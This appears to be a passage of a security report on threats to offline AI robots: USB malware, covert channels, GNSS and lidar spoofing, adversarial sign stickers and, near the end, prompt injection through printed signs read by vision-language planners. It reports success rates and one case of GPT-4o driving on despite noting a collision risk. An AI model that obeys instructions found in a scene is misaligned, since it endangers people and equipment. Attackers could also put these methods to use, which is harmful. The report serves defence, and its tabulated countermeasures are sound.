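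Newer figures are less extreme. Dragos reported finding outside connections into the control network in about a third of its customer engagements in 2020, 70% in 2021 and 53% in 2022. These swings probably reflect which customers hired Dragos each year as much as any real change. Even so, a manager who believes a plant is isolated has perhaps an even chance of being wrong.

Forgotten connections have let attacks through. In January 2003 the Slammer worm reached the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio through a contractor's line that bypassed the firewall, and it disabled a safety display for almost five hours. The reactor was already shut down. ThaiCERT's *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026) described an espionage campaign against organisations whose critical networks had no direct access to the internet. The intruders broke into internet-facing systems, moved inward from there, and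 kept their access for up to ten years. They did not need a USB drive because the organisations had private networks rather than air gaps.

An AI agent kept off networks can easily acquire a link to one. A technician may plug a laptop into a refinery robot in the morning and connect the same laptop to the office Wi-Fi in the afternoon. A supplier may have fitted a modem years ago for remote support, or the equipment may contain a radio that nobody listed. An operator who wants to maintain an air gap has to keep checking for these links, because every repair or upgrade can add one.

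Byres was largely right that real air gaps were rare, but the evidence is weaker for his claim that they don't work because a USB drive is just another pathway into the system. His company made industrial firewalls, so he had a commercial interest in that conclusion. The claim also treats a USB drive as equivalent to a forgotten modem. An intruder can use a modem at any time, from any country, while a drive crosses the gap only when somebody carries it, and the attacker needs software in place on both sides.

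ESET judges that breaking into an air-gapped network takes far more resources than breaking into a connected one, and says that only advanced espionage groups, usually backed by governments, have built tools for it. ESET considered it remarkable that GoldenJackal had built two toolsets in five years. This is a fair reply to Byres, though it rests on the cases that investigators found. It may also become weaker because AI models now write much of the code that skilled programmers used to write, which could let smaller groups build such tools. Those groups would still have to get a drive carried to the right computer.

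### Leaks by sound, light, heat and radio

Researchers have found many ways to get data out of an isolated computer without carrying it on a drive. The computer must already be running malicious software, which makes some part of the computer vary in a pattern that a nearby receiver can detect. Most of this research comes from Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. ISA, a professional society for automation engineers, lists channels that use radio waves from wiring, sound from fans and hard drives, flickering indicator lights, and changes in electric power. In a 2014 demonstration, an isolated computer sent data to a nearby mobile phone by FM radio. The newest method, SPECTER, dates from October 2026. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how it signals by switching the power to USB devices, for example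 by changing how a phone charges.

Most published ranges run from less than a metre to a few tens of metres, but speeds vary much more. Heat passing between two computers side by side has carried up to about 8 bits an hour, while some light and radio channels reach a thousand bits a second or more in good conditions.

| What leaves | Size | At 8 bits an hour | At 1,000 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
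| An encryption key | 256 bits | 32 hours | A quarter of a second |
| A page of plain text | 16,000 bits | 83 days | 16 seconds |
| A small photograph | 1 megabyte | 114 years | 2.2 hours |
| The weights of a modest AI model | 10 gigabytes | Over a million years | 2.5 years |

These channels therefore threaten passwords and keys much more than they threaten large files. An attacker is unlikely to steal the refinery robot's language model through a blinking light, because the whole model fits on a USB drive.

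ESET found no publicly confirmed attack, in 15 years of cases, that used any of these channels. ISA gives one supposed example, badBIOS, in which a security researcher reported in 2013 that infected computers were communicating by sound. Other researchers never confirmed the report, so it is safer to rely on ESET's statement that nobody has published a peer-reviewed analysis of any such sighting.

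Attacks that send data out through a covert channel, such as a flickering light, may happen without leaving a trace in any log. But a spy who has software on an isolated computer usually got it there on a drive, and the same drive can carry data out faster than most covert channels. The exception is a site where drives go in but never come out. A covert channel would be worth the effort there, so the operator might reasonably keep phones out of the room and cover the windows.

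### Checking what crosses the gap

ESET based its advice on what the 17 sets of tools had in common. It recommends that operators remove or disable USB ports wherever they can, clean every drive before it goes into an isolated computer, and prevent computers from running programs directly from a drive. It also suggests examining the isolated computers regularly and keeping email off the connected computers in the chain, because many of the attacks began with an email. ESET argues that operators should take these steps before worrying about fans and indicator lights. That order is sensible, but ESET did not measure how many attacks any of the steps would have prevented.

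Disabling a port is the most certain of these measures but often the least practical, because an isolated agent still needs work orders and its owner still wants its logs. The US Defense Department tried a broad version in 2008, after a worm spread through military networks. iTnews' *US military bans USB thumb drives* reports that the ban covered everything from hard drives to cameras and some printers. The department relaxed it in early 2010, allowing approved drives for essential work. No public figures show how the ban affected the number of infections.

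Operators who need drives can set up an inspection station, a separate computer that scans each drive before it is used. This would probably have caught the old self-copying software in the Japanese case. It is less reliable against a group such as GoldenJackal, because antivirus software is best at recognising malware that has already been reported, and the first public description of the embassy tools came five years after the attack. A stricter station copies only the files the site needs onto a second drive that never leaves the building. This keeps out anything hidden elsewhere on the first drive, but it doesn't stop a harmful file that the site asked for, such as a tampered update from the robot's maker.

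Honeywell, which sells inspection stations, reported in 2024 that about half of the malicious software its stations had blocked was designed to spread by USB, up from 9% in 2019. These figures cover only what the stations blocked, so they don't measure how much got past.

Encrypted USB drives don't solve the problem either. Some governments in Asia and the Pacific used drives that open only with a password and special software. TechRadar's *Dangerous new malware can crack encrypted USB drives* reports that attackers used a tampered version of that software to steal information from government computers.

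Limiting the number of drives may do more. The Japanese prefecture of Mie checked all 12,357 of the USB drives in its offices and found malicious software on 47, or about one in 263, according to 三村 (2026), in *三重県、USBメモリ1万2,357個の調査を完了*. Nearly a third of the drives were employees' own, and the prefecture has since got rid of those. Suppose that a site admitted a different drive on each of 250 working days and that each had the same chance of infection as a drive in Mie. The chance of admitting at least one infected drive in the year would be

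$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{263}\right)^{250} \approx 61\%$$

For a site that admitted only ten drives in the year, the same formula gives about 4%. That figure holds only if nobody plugs the drives into connected computers between visits, where they could be infected. Most of the infections would be ordinary ones that do little harm without a network. Japan's government seems to think the problem goes beyond one prefecture, since it will inspect how municipalities across the country use USB drives, according to *Japan launches nationwide USB security review after military malware incident* (Nakanishi, 2026).

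If the refinery robot's logs leave through a data diode that only lets data out, no one has to fetch them on a drive. This removes one of the regular carriers for the two-way exchange that GoldenJackal relied on. But malicious software that got in by another route could send stolen data out through the diode without waiting for a drive. An operator who mainly fears sabotage should accept that tradeoff, but one who mainly fears a leak might do better to keep the drives and check them as carefully on the way out as on the way in.

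## False signals sent to sensors

Even at a site that allows no removable drives in or out, a robot needs sensors to navigate. The refinery robot's camera, lidar and satellite receiver take in outside signals all day, and nobody can scan those signals before they reach the sensors.

### From a signal to a movement

In one measurement, the robot's receiver uses radio signals from satellites to calculate that the robot has gone 23 metres along a pipe. The robot's software also predicts the distance without the satellites. It uses the turning of the wheels and data from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, and gets 20 metres.

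The software then combines the two figures, usually with a Kalman filter, a standard method that gives more weight to whichever source is normally more precise. Suppose that errors in the prediction have a standard deviation of 0.8 metres and errors in the satellite reading 0.6 metres. The weight of the satellite reading is

$$K = \frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.6^2} = 0.64$$

so the filter moves its estimate 64% of the way from the prediction to the reading, to 20 + 0.64 × 3 = 21.92 metres. The planner acts on that estimate. If the satellite reading was false and the robot had really gone 20 metres, it will stop almost two metres short of the valve it came to inspect, and may photograph the wrong one.

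*SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces how errors like this cause crashes. In one example, false laser light makes a lidar miss an object, the planner makes a mistake, and the car hits the object. This happens only if the lidar dominates the combined sensor estimate and the attacker sustains the false signal almost continuously. An attack can fail at any stage, so the design of the later stages matters as much as the sensor.

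An air gap does not block false signals at any of these stages, because sensors pick up light or radio waves from their surroundings without a network. Closing this entry point completely would mean disabling the robot's sensors. Topcu and colleagues point out more generally that autonomous systems work in surroundings that have no clear boundary and may include adversaries.

Most sensors also cannot verify who sent a signal. A networked computer can require a password or digital signature before it accepts a message, but a pulse of light carries neither. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that the false signal travels through the same physical channel as the true one, so the sensor treats it as legitimate. Wheel counters and inertial sensors are harder to send false signals to because they measure the robot's own motion, though researchers have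 disturbed some inertial sensors with loud sound at close range.

### Blocked and forged satellite signals

A satellite receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. GNSS is the general name for these satellite systems, which include the American GPS and the European Galileo. The signals are extremely weak when they arrive. Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* compares them to the light of a 50-watt bulb 22,000 kilometres away.

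Jamming blocks out satellite navigation signals with noise, so the receiver has no position to report. Spoofing sends counterfeit signals that make the receiver report a wrong position. *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airline trade association IATA, treats spoofing as the greater danger because pilots usually notice jamming at once, but a false position can appear without warning. This also applies to a robot, which can stop if it loses its position but has no obvious reason to stop if the position is false.

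The US military encrypts its own GPS signals, but the civilian ones are open to everybody and easy to imitate. In June 2012, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security, Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas used false GPS signals to take control of a drone. University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) describes this as the first known demonstration that such a takeover was technically possible. Iran had said some months earlier that it had captured an American military drone by spoofing, but nobody had proved it.

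Humphreys gave the details to a U.S. House subcommittee a month later. The target, an $80,000 helicopter drone of a kind police forces used, was hovering 50 feet above the desert at White Sands, New Mexico, when the team's false signals made it seem to be rising. Its flight controller compensated by lowering it, and a safety pilot had to take over about ten feet from the ground. He told the subcommittee the transmitter was half a mile away, but his laboratory's article in Scientific American says about half a kilometre.

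The drone still went down even though it had an altimeter and inertial sensors as well as the satellite receiver. The receiver also ran a standard integrity check, which looks for a satellite whose signal is inconsistent with the others. The forged signals were all consistent with one another, so the check did not detect them.

The team had permission and used equipment it had designed itself, and it controlled the hovering target only briefly. Humphreys thought at the time that the average person could not build such a device, but that cheaper radio technology was bringing it within reach of ordinary criminals. In 2013, his group led a 65-metre yacht off course in the Mediterranean with the owner's consent.

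### Interference with aircraft and ships

Interference has since become routine in parts of the world. IATA's aircraft figures come from flight recordings, which makes them more reliable than pilots' reports. Nozare.lv's *GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā desmit mēnešos samazinājies par 27,7%* (2026) gives the Latvian figures, which come from the country's air navigation company.

| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights, worldwide | Cases in Latvian airspace |
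|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 | no figure |
| 2022 | 30.9 | 26 |
| 2023 | 39.9 | 342 |
| 2024 | 56.1 | 820 |
| 2025 | 57.1 (provisional) | 1,276 |
| 2026, January to October | no figure | 848 |

The worldwide rate doubled between 2021 and 2024 and then almost levelled off. The press often reports a more alarming figure, a 220% rise in the number of events over the same three years, which AviationPros' *EASA and IATA Publish Comprehensive Plan to Mitigate Risks of GNSS Interference* quotes from the same IATA programme. Much of that increase must come from the growing number of flights that the programme records. In Latvia, the total for the first ten months of 2026 was 27.7% lower than a year earlier.

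A recorded loss usually means jamming. IATA is still developing a way to identify spoofing in its flight data, so it relies on incident reports instead. IATA (2026) found that spoofing reports rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025, compared with 67% for jamming. Airlines may have become better at recognising and reporting spoofing, so the true increase could be smaller, but spoofing, the more dangerous kind of interference, still seems to be growing faster.

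Interference also occurs far from any front line. *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (Noëth, 2026) reports a disruption on 9 November in and around Dutch airspace. The US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) that the Federal Aviation Administration had no defined way to monitor all such threats in real time. *Boeing’s Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing has fitted software to log when and where its aircraft show symptoms of interference.

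The worst recent case at sea has been in the Gulf. After the war between Iran and the United States and Israel began in early 2026, interference affected roughly 1,100 ships. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* reports that ships appeared on tracking maps at airports, at inland sites and on top of a nuclear power station. Schuler's *Electronic Fog of War* (2026) describes ships off the United Arab Emirates that falsely appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which advises merchant ships in the region, recorded less interference by early May than in March, calling it "sporadic" (JMIC, 2026), but was still warning of it in August.

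GPS spoofing extends well beyond one war. RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, reports in *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) that a Georgia Tech study of 367,000 ships identified 22 places where spoofing is concentrated. It also cites the grounding of the container ship MSC Antonia near Jeddah in May 2025, in which maritime analysts suspected satellite interference.

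IATA names military forces as the largest source of deliberate interference with civil aviation, and much of their jamming is probably meant for drones and missiles. Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation told Lloyd's List that countries near Iran had turned on their drone defences and that "the entire region is full of noise from lots of sources". A robot at a refinery on the Gulf coast could lose its position, or get a false one, because of a transmission aimed at something else. The invented 1% risk from sensors in the earlier calculation might suit a refinery in Ohio, but it would be far too low for the Gulf coast if it included the robot being put out of action. An air gap would not reduce that risk.

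Few of these events have led to accidents, because crews can also navigate with good inertial sensors and radio beacons on the ground, or ask air traffic control where they are. An offline robot may have fewer alternatives and no one to ask for its position. It may also stay without a position for some time after the interference stops. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases.

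### False returns in a lidar

A lidar fires laser pulses in many directions and measures how long each takes to return. Since light travels at a known speed, the delay gives the distance. Thousands of these measurements form a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. Laser light from another source can add false points to that picture or hide real ones.

Until recently, most experiments tested one old model of sensor in a laboratory, so it was unclear whether the attack mattered in practice. Takami Sato and colleagues addressed this in two studies at NDSS, an academic security conference. The first, in 2024, tested nine commercial lidars, old and new, and three main types of object-recognition software. The researchers could make older sensors detect false objects of their choosing. Newer sensors that vary the timing of their pulses largely resisted this, but many could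 still be made to miss real objects. Sensors that mark their own pulses to recognise the echoes were the best protected against missing objects.

The second study, in 2025, was done on a test track, with the target vehicle driving at up to 60 km/h and the attack starting from as far as 110 metres away. The researchers hid an obstacle from the lidar in at least 96% of attempts, down to a distance of 20 metres, about where a car at that speed has to start braking. A refined version of the attack also worked on recent sensors that mark their pulses. The researchers also tried the attack on a vehicle running widely used self-driving software, so the result doesn't depend on a lidar tested by itself.

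Sato's team needed a great deal of engineering to keep the false signal on a moving target, and few attackers could repeat it. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) likewise argues that spoofing from outside is hard to sustain against moving machines, because it needs precise aim and constant contact with the sensor. The paper is about malware already planted inside a lidar. Light signals can switch this malware on from a distance, which is worrying for an offline machine because the lidar would act as a receiver for an attacker's commands.

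A slow robot on a fixed route is an easier target than a car. Many robots find their position by matching lidar measurements against a stored map, and false points can spoil the match. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack of this sort, on a robot travelling a long distance. The method often failed in places with many distinctive features, such as city streets and indoor spaces. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) improved on it in those places. A refinery full of pipes and tanks also has many such features, so its operator can no longer count on them for protection.

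Better sensors will help, but none yet removes the problem. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) cites earlier findings that a car could still fail to detect a pedestrian despite existing defences, and proposes rebuilding the scene from the raw light the sensor receives. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a prototype chip that marks its pulses in both strength and timing. The method protected 73% of the point cloud when applied to measured data under attack. That is much better than a point cloud that is mostly noise, but the remaining 27% could still include a pedestrian.

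All of these are experiments. There seems to be no public record of anyone maliciously spoofing a lidar on a working vehicle, whereas satellite interference affects thousands of flights. An attacker needs a clear line of sight and, on present evidence, has to be within about a hundred metres, so a high fence and a guard protect against lidar spoofing better than an air gap does.

### Comparing a reading with a prediction

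The Kalman filter in the earlier example accepted a satellite reading that was three metres away from its prediction. Most well-designed systems test the gap first. They square it and divide by the variance expected when every sensor is working properly:

$$d^2 = \frac{(\text{measured} - \text{predicted})^2}{\text{expected variance of the gap}}$$

If the errors follow the usual bell curve, this score stays below 3.84 for 95% of genuine readings. The refinery robot's expected variance is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so the standard deviation of the gap is one metre. A gap of three metres scores 9, so the software discards the reading and the estimate stays at the correct 20 metres instead of moving to 21.92.

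The threshold also rejects 5% of genuine readings. For a receiver that reports once a second, that is about one good reading every 20 seconds, which does little harm if the robot merely ignores the reading but would be intolerable if the robot stopped each time. Designers can raise the threshold to 10.83, which accepts 99.9% of genuine readings. False alarms would then come about every 17 minutes, but the three-metre gap would go undetected.

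The test detects smaller errors when the robot's prediction is more precise. If the robot's wheels slipped on oil and its prediction had a standard deviation of three metres, the same gap would score just under 1 and the software would accept it. Humphreys estimated that the better inertial sensors in large aircraft could cut the false acceleration that goes unnoticed to about a fifth of the figure for a small drone, but only if the navigation system is designed to look for the discrepancy. False signals misled the White Sands drone even though it had inertial sensors. Humphreys also warned that neither autopilot nor pilot may notice an error that builds up gradually.

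The check that failed at White Sands compared satellite signals with each other, and the attacker was imitating all of them. A useful comparison needs a source that the attacker doesn't control. For lidar, Nagata and colleagues compare the robot's apparent movement with what its inertial sensors record. In their tests, this detected their own attack and reduced the drift it caused. Most autonomous machines already have the sensors for this check, and it doesn't require a network.

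Disconnection removes some outside checks on a robot's sensors. A connected robot could receive warnings of nearby interference, and control room staff could see at once if its reported position jumped across the site. Without a link, the robot has to resolve every disagreement between its sensors by itself. The operator can partly compensate by placing surveyed markers around the site or by programming the robot to stop when its sensors disagree for more than a few seconds.

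### Signatures in the satellite signal

In 2012 Humphreys asked the US government to fund a cryptographic signature for civilian GPS signals. GPS still has no such signature in regular civilian service, but Europe's Galileo system has a free authentication service, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which became operational in July 2025.

With OSNMA, a satellite sends a short code along with its usual data. It calculates the code with a secret key and broadcasts the key about half a minute later. The receiver stores the code until the key arrives, then confirms that the key is genuine by tracing it back to a digital signature, which it verifies with a public key already in its memory. Then it recalculates the code. If the result matches, the data came from Galileo, because nobody else had the key when the code arrived.

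The satellites transmit everything this procedure needs except the first public key, so it works on a machine with no network connection if someone has installed that key beforehand. The receiver also needs its own clock, accurate to within about half a minute, to be sure that the code came before the key used to check it. A cheap quartz clock may drift that far in a few weeks. A connected device can correct its clock over the internet, while an offline robot needs a better clock or a technician to set it. Older receivers may also need new software, which a technician has to bring to the machine.

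OSNMA signs the contents of the message, but a receiver calculates its position from when each signal arrives, which the signature doesn't cover. It therefore makes spoofing harder but not impossible. It doesn't protect against jamming, which is still the more common problem. OSNMA is still worth having on an offline robot that relies on satellites, because it is one of the few ways a sensor can check who sent a signal.

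### Drones without a radio link

Military drones are the best example of a machine that does better after losing a connection. In the war in Ukraine, pilots steer ordinary small attack drones by radio while watching their video, and both armies jam the frequencies the drones use. A drone that loses its link in the last few hundred metres usually misses.

Engineers have found two ways around this. One is to have software on the drone navigate by camera, at least on the final approach. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The numbers don't come from a controlled trial, and units with the newest drones may also have the best pilots, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The other way is to control the drone through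 a fibre-optic cable, thinner than fishing line, that unwinds behind it for ten kilometres or more. Radio jamming doesn't affect the cable, and the drone sends out no radio signal that could reveal its position.

A fibre-optic drone stays connected to its pilot throughout the flight, so an intruder who took over the pilot's computer could take over the drone too. The cable replaces radio, a shared medium in which the enemy can transmit as easily as the pilot. This makes the link closer to the private network described earlier than to an air gap.

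Nets, gunfire and interceptor drones can still stop both drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable and drones that navigate by camera. Cables snag on trees or break, and an enemy can follow one back to the pilot. Smoke, darkness and decoys can defeat camera navigation, as can the altered signs and objects that mislead other machine vision systems. If a camera-guided drone uses satellite navigation for the longer part of its flight, jamming and spoofing can still affect it during that part.

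The gain also depends on how reliable the radio link was. The enemy constantly jams it over a battlefield, so a drone there loses little by giving it up. Most civilian machines have a link that works nearly all the time, and it may save them when a sensor goes wrong. At White Sands, the drone survived because a person could take control. Many drones have a routine for a lost link, such as flying back to base, but as Scientific American points out, this assumes that the drone's navigation is working. In 2010 a US Navy helicopter drone lost its link because of a software fault, failed to turn back, and flew into restricted airspace near Washington for half an hour before its operators regained control.

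In May 2012 a reconnaissance drone in South Korea crashed into its own control station, killing an engineer and injuring two operators. North Korean GPS jamming probably started the chain of events, and the operators then made mistakes. Unlike an aircraft in flight, the refinery robot can stand still until somebody inspects it.

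## Objects and signs that mislead machine vision

The refinery robot's software can misread a real object in its camera's view, so misleading the robot doesn't require sending the camera a false signal.

Researchers study such errors as adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input with a small or bounded change that alters a model's output. If $f$ is the model, $x$ the original image and $\delta$ the change, then

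$$f(x + \delta) \neq f(x), \qquad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the limit on the size of the change. In a digital image, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Someone who alters a real object can't adjust every pixel, so the limit is usually on area instead: a sticker may look like anything, but it covers only part of the scene.

The effect also has to last while the machine moves. At 40 metres, a road sign appears a quarter as wide in the image as it does at 10 metres, so fine detail disappears. The camera sees the sign from a changing angle, in sun or shade, and often with some blur. A machine with several cameras sees it from several positions at once. A change that works on one photograph can fail under any of these conditions.

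### The stop-sign experiments

Researchers first showed in 2016 that adversarial examples could work in the physical world, and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts the dispute that followed over whether they would work under realistic viewing conditions. In the best-known experiment, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a real stop sign, and an image classifier misread it in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017).

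A classifier only labels a picture of a sign, but a car needs a detector, which must also find the sign in a street scene. In response to Eykholt's work, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that his signs did not fool the standard detectors of the time. Other researchers then designed attacks for detectors, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first success against a commercial car's sign recognition.

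Results from one car are weak evidence about cars in general. The best evidence from several cars comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, which made five pairings of car and sign. They tried three published methods of hiding a sign from a detector. Because carmakers keep their software secret, they designed the altered signs using two public models, then tested whether the signs also worked on the cars.

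That gave 30 combinations, and the team ran each one three times. The car recognised the sign every time in 28 of them and missed it every time in the other two, so the attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against models other than those the attacks were designed on.

Both successful attacks were on the same car's recognition of stop signs. One used Eykholt's method, which had worked on unfamiliar vision models only 18.9% of the time in the original tests. A low average success rate therefore doesn't mean that a particular car is safe.

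### How remembering a sign changes the result

Three of the four cars stored a sign's type and position as soon as they detected it. When the researchers showed these cars a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove on, the cars still reacted as if it were there. The cars cleared the sign from memory only after passing its position.

With such a memory, hiding a sign has to work during the whole approach, while a fake sign has to work only once. Suppose the approach contains $m$ periods, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack works in each period with probability $x$. Wang and colleagues calculate the chances as

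$$P(\text{hiding}) = x^m, \qquad P(\text{faking}) = 1 - (1 - x)^m$$

If an attack works half the time on single images ($x$ = 50%) and there are five periods, it has about a 3% chance of hiding a sign and about a 97% chance of faking one. When the team applied this reasoning to Eykholt's method, on the kind of model it was designed for, the success rate fell from 57% to 7%.

But memory can't be the main reason the cars resisted, because the one car without it recognised the sign in all its tests, and the only car that missed signs had memory. More likely, the cars' own models differ too much from the public ones. The team also didn't try fake signs on the four cars, so the prediction that faking is easier rests on calculation and tests with public models.

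The tests may make hiding a sign from a car look harder than it is on the road. The researchers drove at 5 miles an hour for safety, which gave each car about 22 seconds to spot a sign from 50 metres away. At 25 miles an hour, a car would have had less than five seconds.

### From one image to a whole vehicle

Even without a long memory, driving software rarely acts on a single image. A tracker follows each object from frame to frame and drops it only after several misses in a row. Suppose that an altered sign makes the detector miss it in 60% of frames, and that the car will ignore the sign only if the detector misses it in all ten of the last frames before the car has to brake. If the frames were independent, the chance of this would be

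$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$$

or about 0.6%. Anyone who took the 60% as the danger to the car would overestimate it a hundredfold.

But the frames aren't independent. At 30 miles an hour and 20 frames a second, ten frames cover about seven metres of road, so they show nearly the same picture in the same light. The miss rate also changes with distance. An average of 60% over the whole approach is compatible with a rate of either 98% or 10% just before the braking point. Even if the frames were independent, the chance of ten misses in a row there would be about 82% at the higher rate and practically zero at the lower.

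Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether altered stop signs would make a self-driving car fail to stop. They filmed the signs on a real road, recorded how often detectors missed them at each distance, and used those rates in a simulation of a car with a tracker, a planner and controls. The most effective of the earlier attacks hid the sign in 71% of frames. But none of the five combinations of attack and detector made the simulated car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles an hour, because the detectors found the sign again before the car had to brake.

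The researchers then redesigned the attacks to account for the whole vehicle, and the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average. The earlier failures therefore came partly from poor attack design, so an operator can't rely on such attacks failing. The simulation treated neighbouring frames at the same distance as independent, which may understate how often many misses occur in a row.

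Controls that act after the vision model can also correct its errors. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested three publicly available driving programs in a simulated town. Printed patterns stopped the cars in all three. Steering a car out of its lane was much harder because, although the patterns misled the vision model, the error was corrected by the steering controller or by rules that compared the planned path with the car's satellite position. When the team switched off those rules in one program, the car left its lane.

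This protection depends on a correct satellite position, so the interference now common around the Gulf could weaken it. The results suggest that an object in the refinery robot's path is more likely to stop it than to steer it into a pump. If the robot stopped, the operator would lose a day's inspections but probably no equipment.

Disconnection does make it harder to alter camera images digitally, because an attacker needs access to data inside the machine to do so. In *Off the Rails* (2026), printed patches reduced one simulated driving planner's performance by no more than 3.3%, but digital changes to the camera image reduced it far more.

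Many newer robots run a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, leaving fewer separate parts to catch a mistake. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), a printed patch made a real robot arm pick up the wrong object in 8 of 15 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 75%.

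*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tests a defence similar to the navigation check described earlier on another robot arm. The defence compares where the arm appears in the image with where the robot's position sensors place it, and this kind of check doesn't need a network. Without an attack, the arm completed its task in 19 of 20 trials, and a patch cut this to 5. With the defence on, the system detected the attack in all 20 trials and completed the task in 16. The test covered only one task in a laboratory.

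### Signs that a robot can read

The refinery robot's planner can also read words in its camera images if it runs a vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text. A sign can mislead such a model even when the model reads it correctly, because the model may treat the words as an instruction. This is a prompt injection delivered through the camera.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on three simulated or recorded tasks. A drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, a car had to choose its next action in traffic, and another drone had to find a police car. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL, a smaller model whose weights anyone can download. The table shows how often the model made the choice the attacker wanted, on images the researchers had not used to prepare the signs.

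| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

InternVL often made the wrong choice even when no sign was present, so its high figures partly reflect ordinary error. GPT-4o made almost no errors when no sign was present, and the signs changed most of its decisions.

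The team then printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car facing an obstacle. GPT-4o chose to drive on in 4% of cases without a sign and in 88% to 93% with one, depending on the arrangement. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17% to 42–54%. In one example, GPT-4o mentioned the risk of a collision in its written reasoning but still chose to drive on.

These results are also for single images. Written signs may remain nearly as effective over a sequence of images, although the traffic-sign studies might suggest a large drop. In simulated flights, a drone approached two roofs as its height, angle and lighting changed. It landed on the safe roof every time without a sign, but on the dangerous roof in 92% of runs with one. Words that are legible in one frame are usually legible in the next, so errors occur together across frames. A planner that asks its model only once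 where to land also can't use ten successive frames to correct a mistake.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, found lower success rates than Burbano and colleagues. They photographed a table where a robot arm was to sort fruit and vegetables, with either one of 20 misleading notes or a harmless note in view. They then asked three models to plan the next action. Over 5,670 trials, the misleading notes succeeded 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never caused the wrong action. Burbano and colleagues had searched systematically for effective signs, which probably explains much of the difference.

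Samarakoon and colleagues also separated noticing a note from obeying it:

$$P(\text{success}) \approx P(\text{model mentions note}) \times P(\text{model obeys} \mid \text{mentions note})$$

GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1% of trials and obeyed 76.7% of the notes it mentioned, so it obeyed the note in about 27% of all trials. Qwen mentioned the note in 24.2% of trials and obeyed only 20.7% of those, or about 5% of all trials. Most of Qwen's advantage came from disregarding notes it had read. All three models had their highest error rates when the operator's command spelled out the sorting rule more fully.

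Qwen's weights are public, so a site can run the model on its own computer. Switching from a remote model to a local one therefore doesn't have to make a robot easier to mislead. All these models are older than the best ones now available, but offline robots may keep old models longer because someone has to bring in each replacement in person.

### Defences for robots that need to read

Burbano and colleagues discussed defences but did not test any. Samarakoon and colleagues tried three simple ones, with these success rates for the misleading notes:

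| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Asking the model again whether the plan fits the command | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering all text in the image before the model receives it | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All three can run without a connection if the planner does. Covering the text did no harm in the sorting task, which required no reading, but the refinery robot has to read valve labels and should obey a sign warning of a gas leak. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (2026) describes a walking robot that uses warning signs to judge which ground is risky, even when the signs give only a general warning. Such a robot would lose useful information if its operator covered every word.

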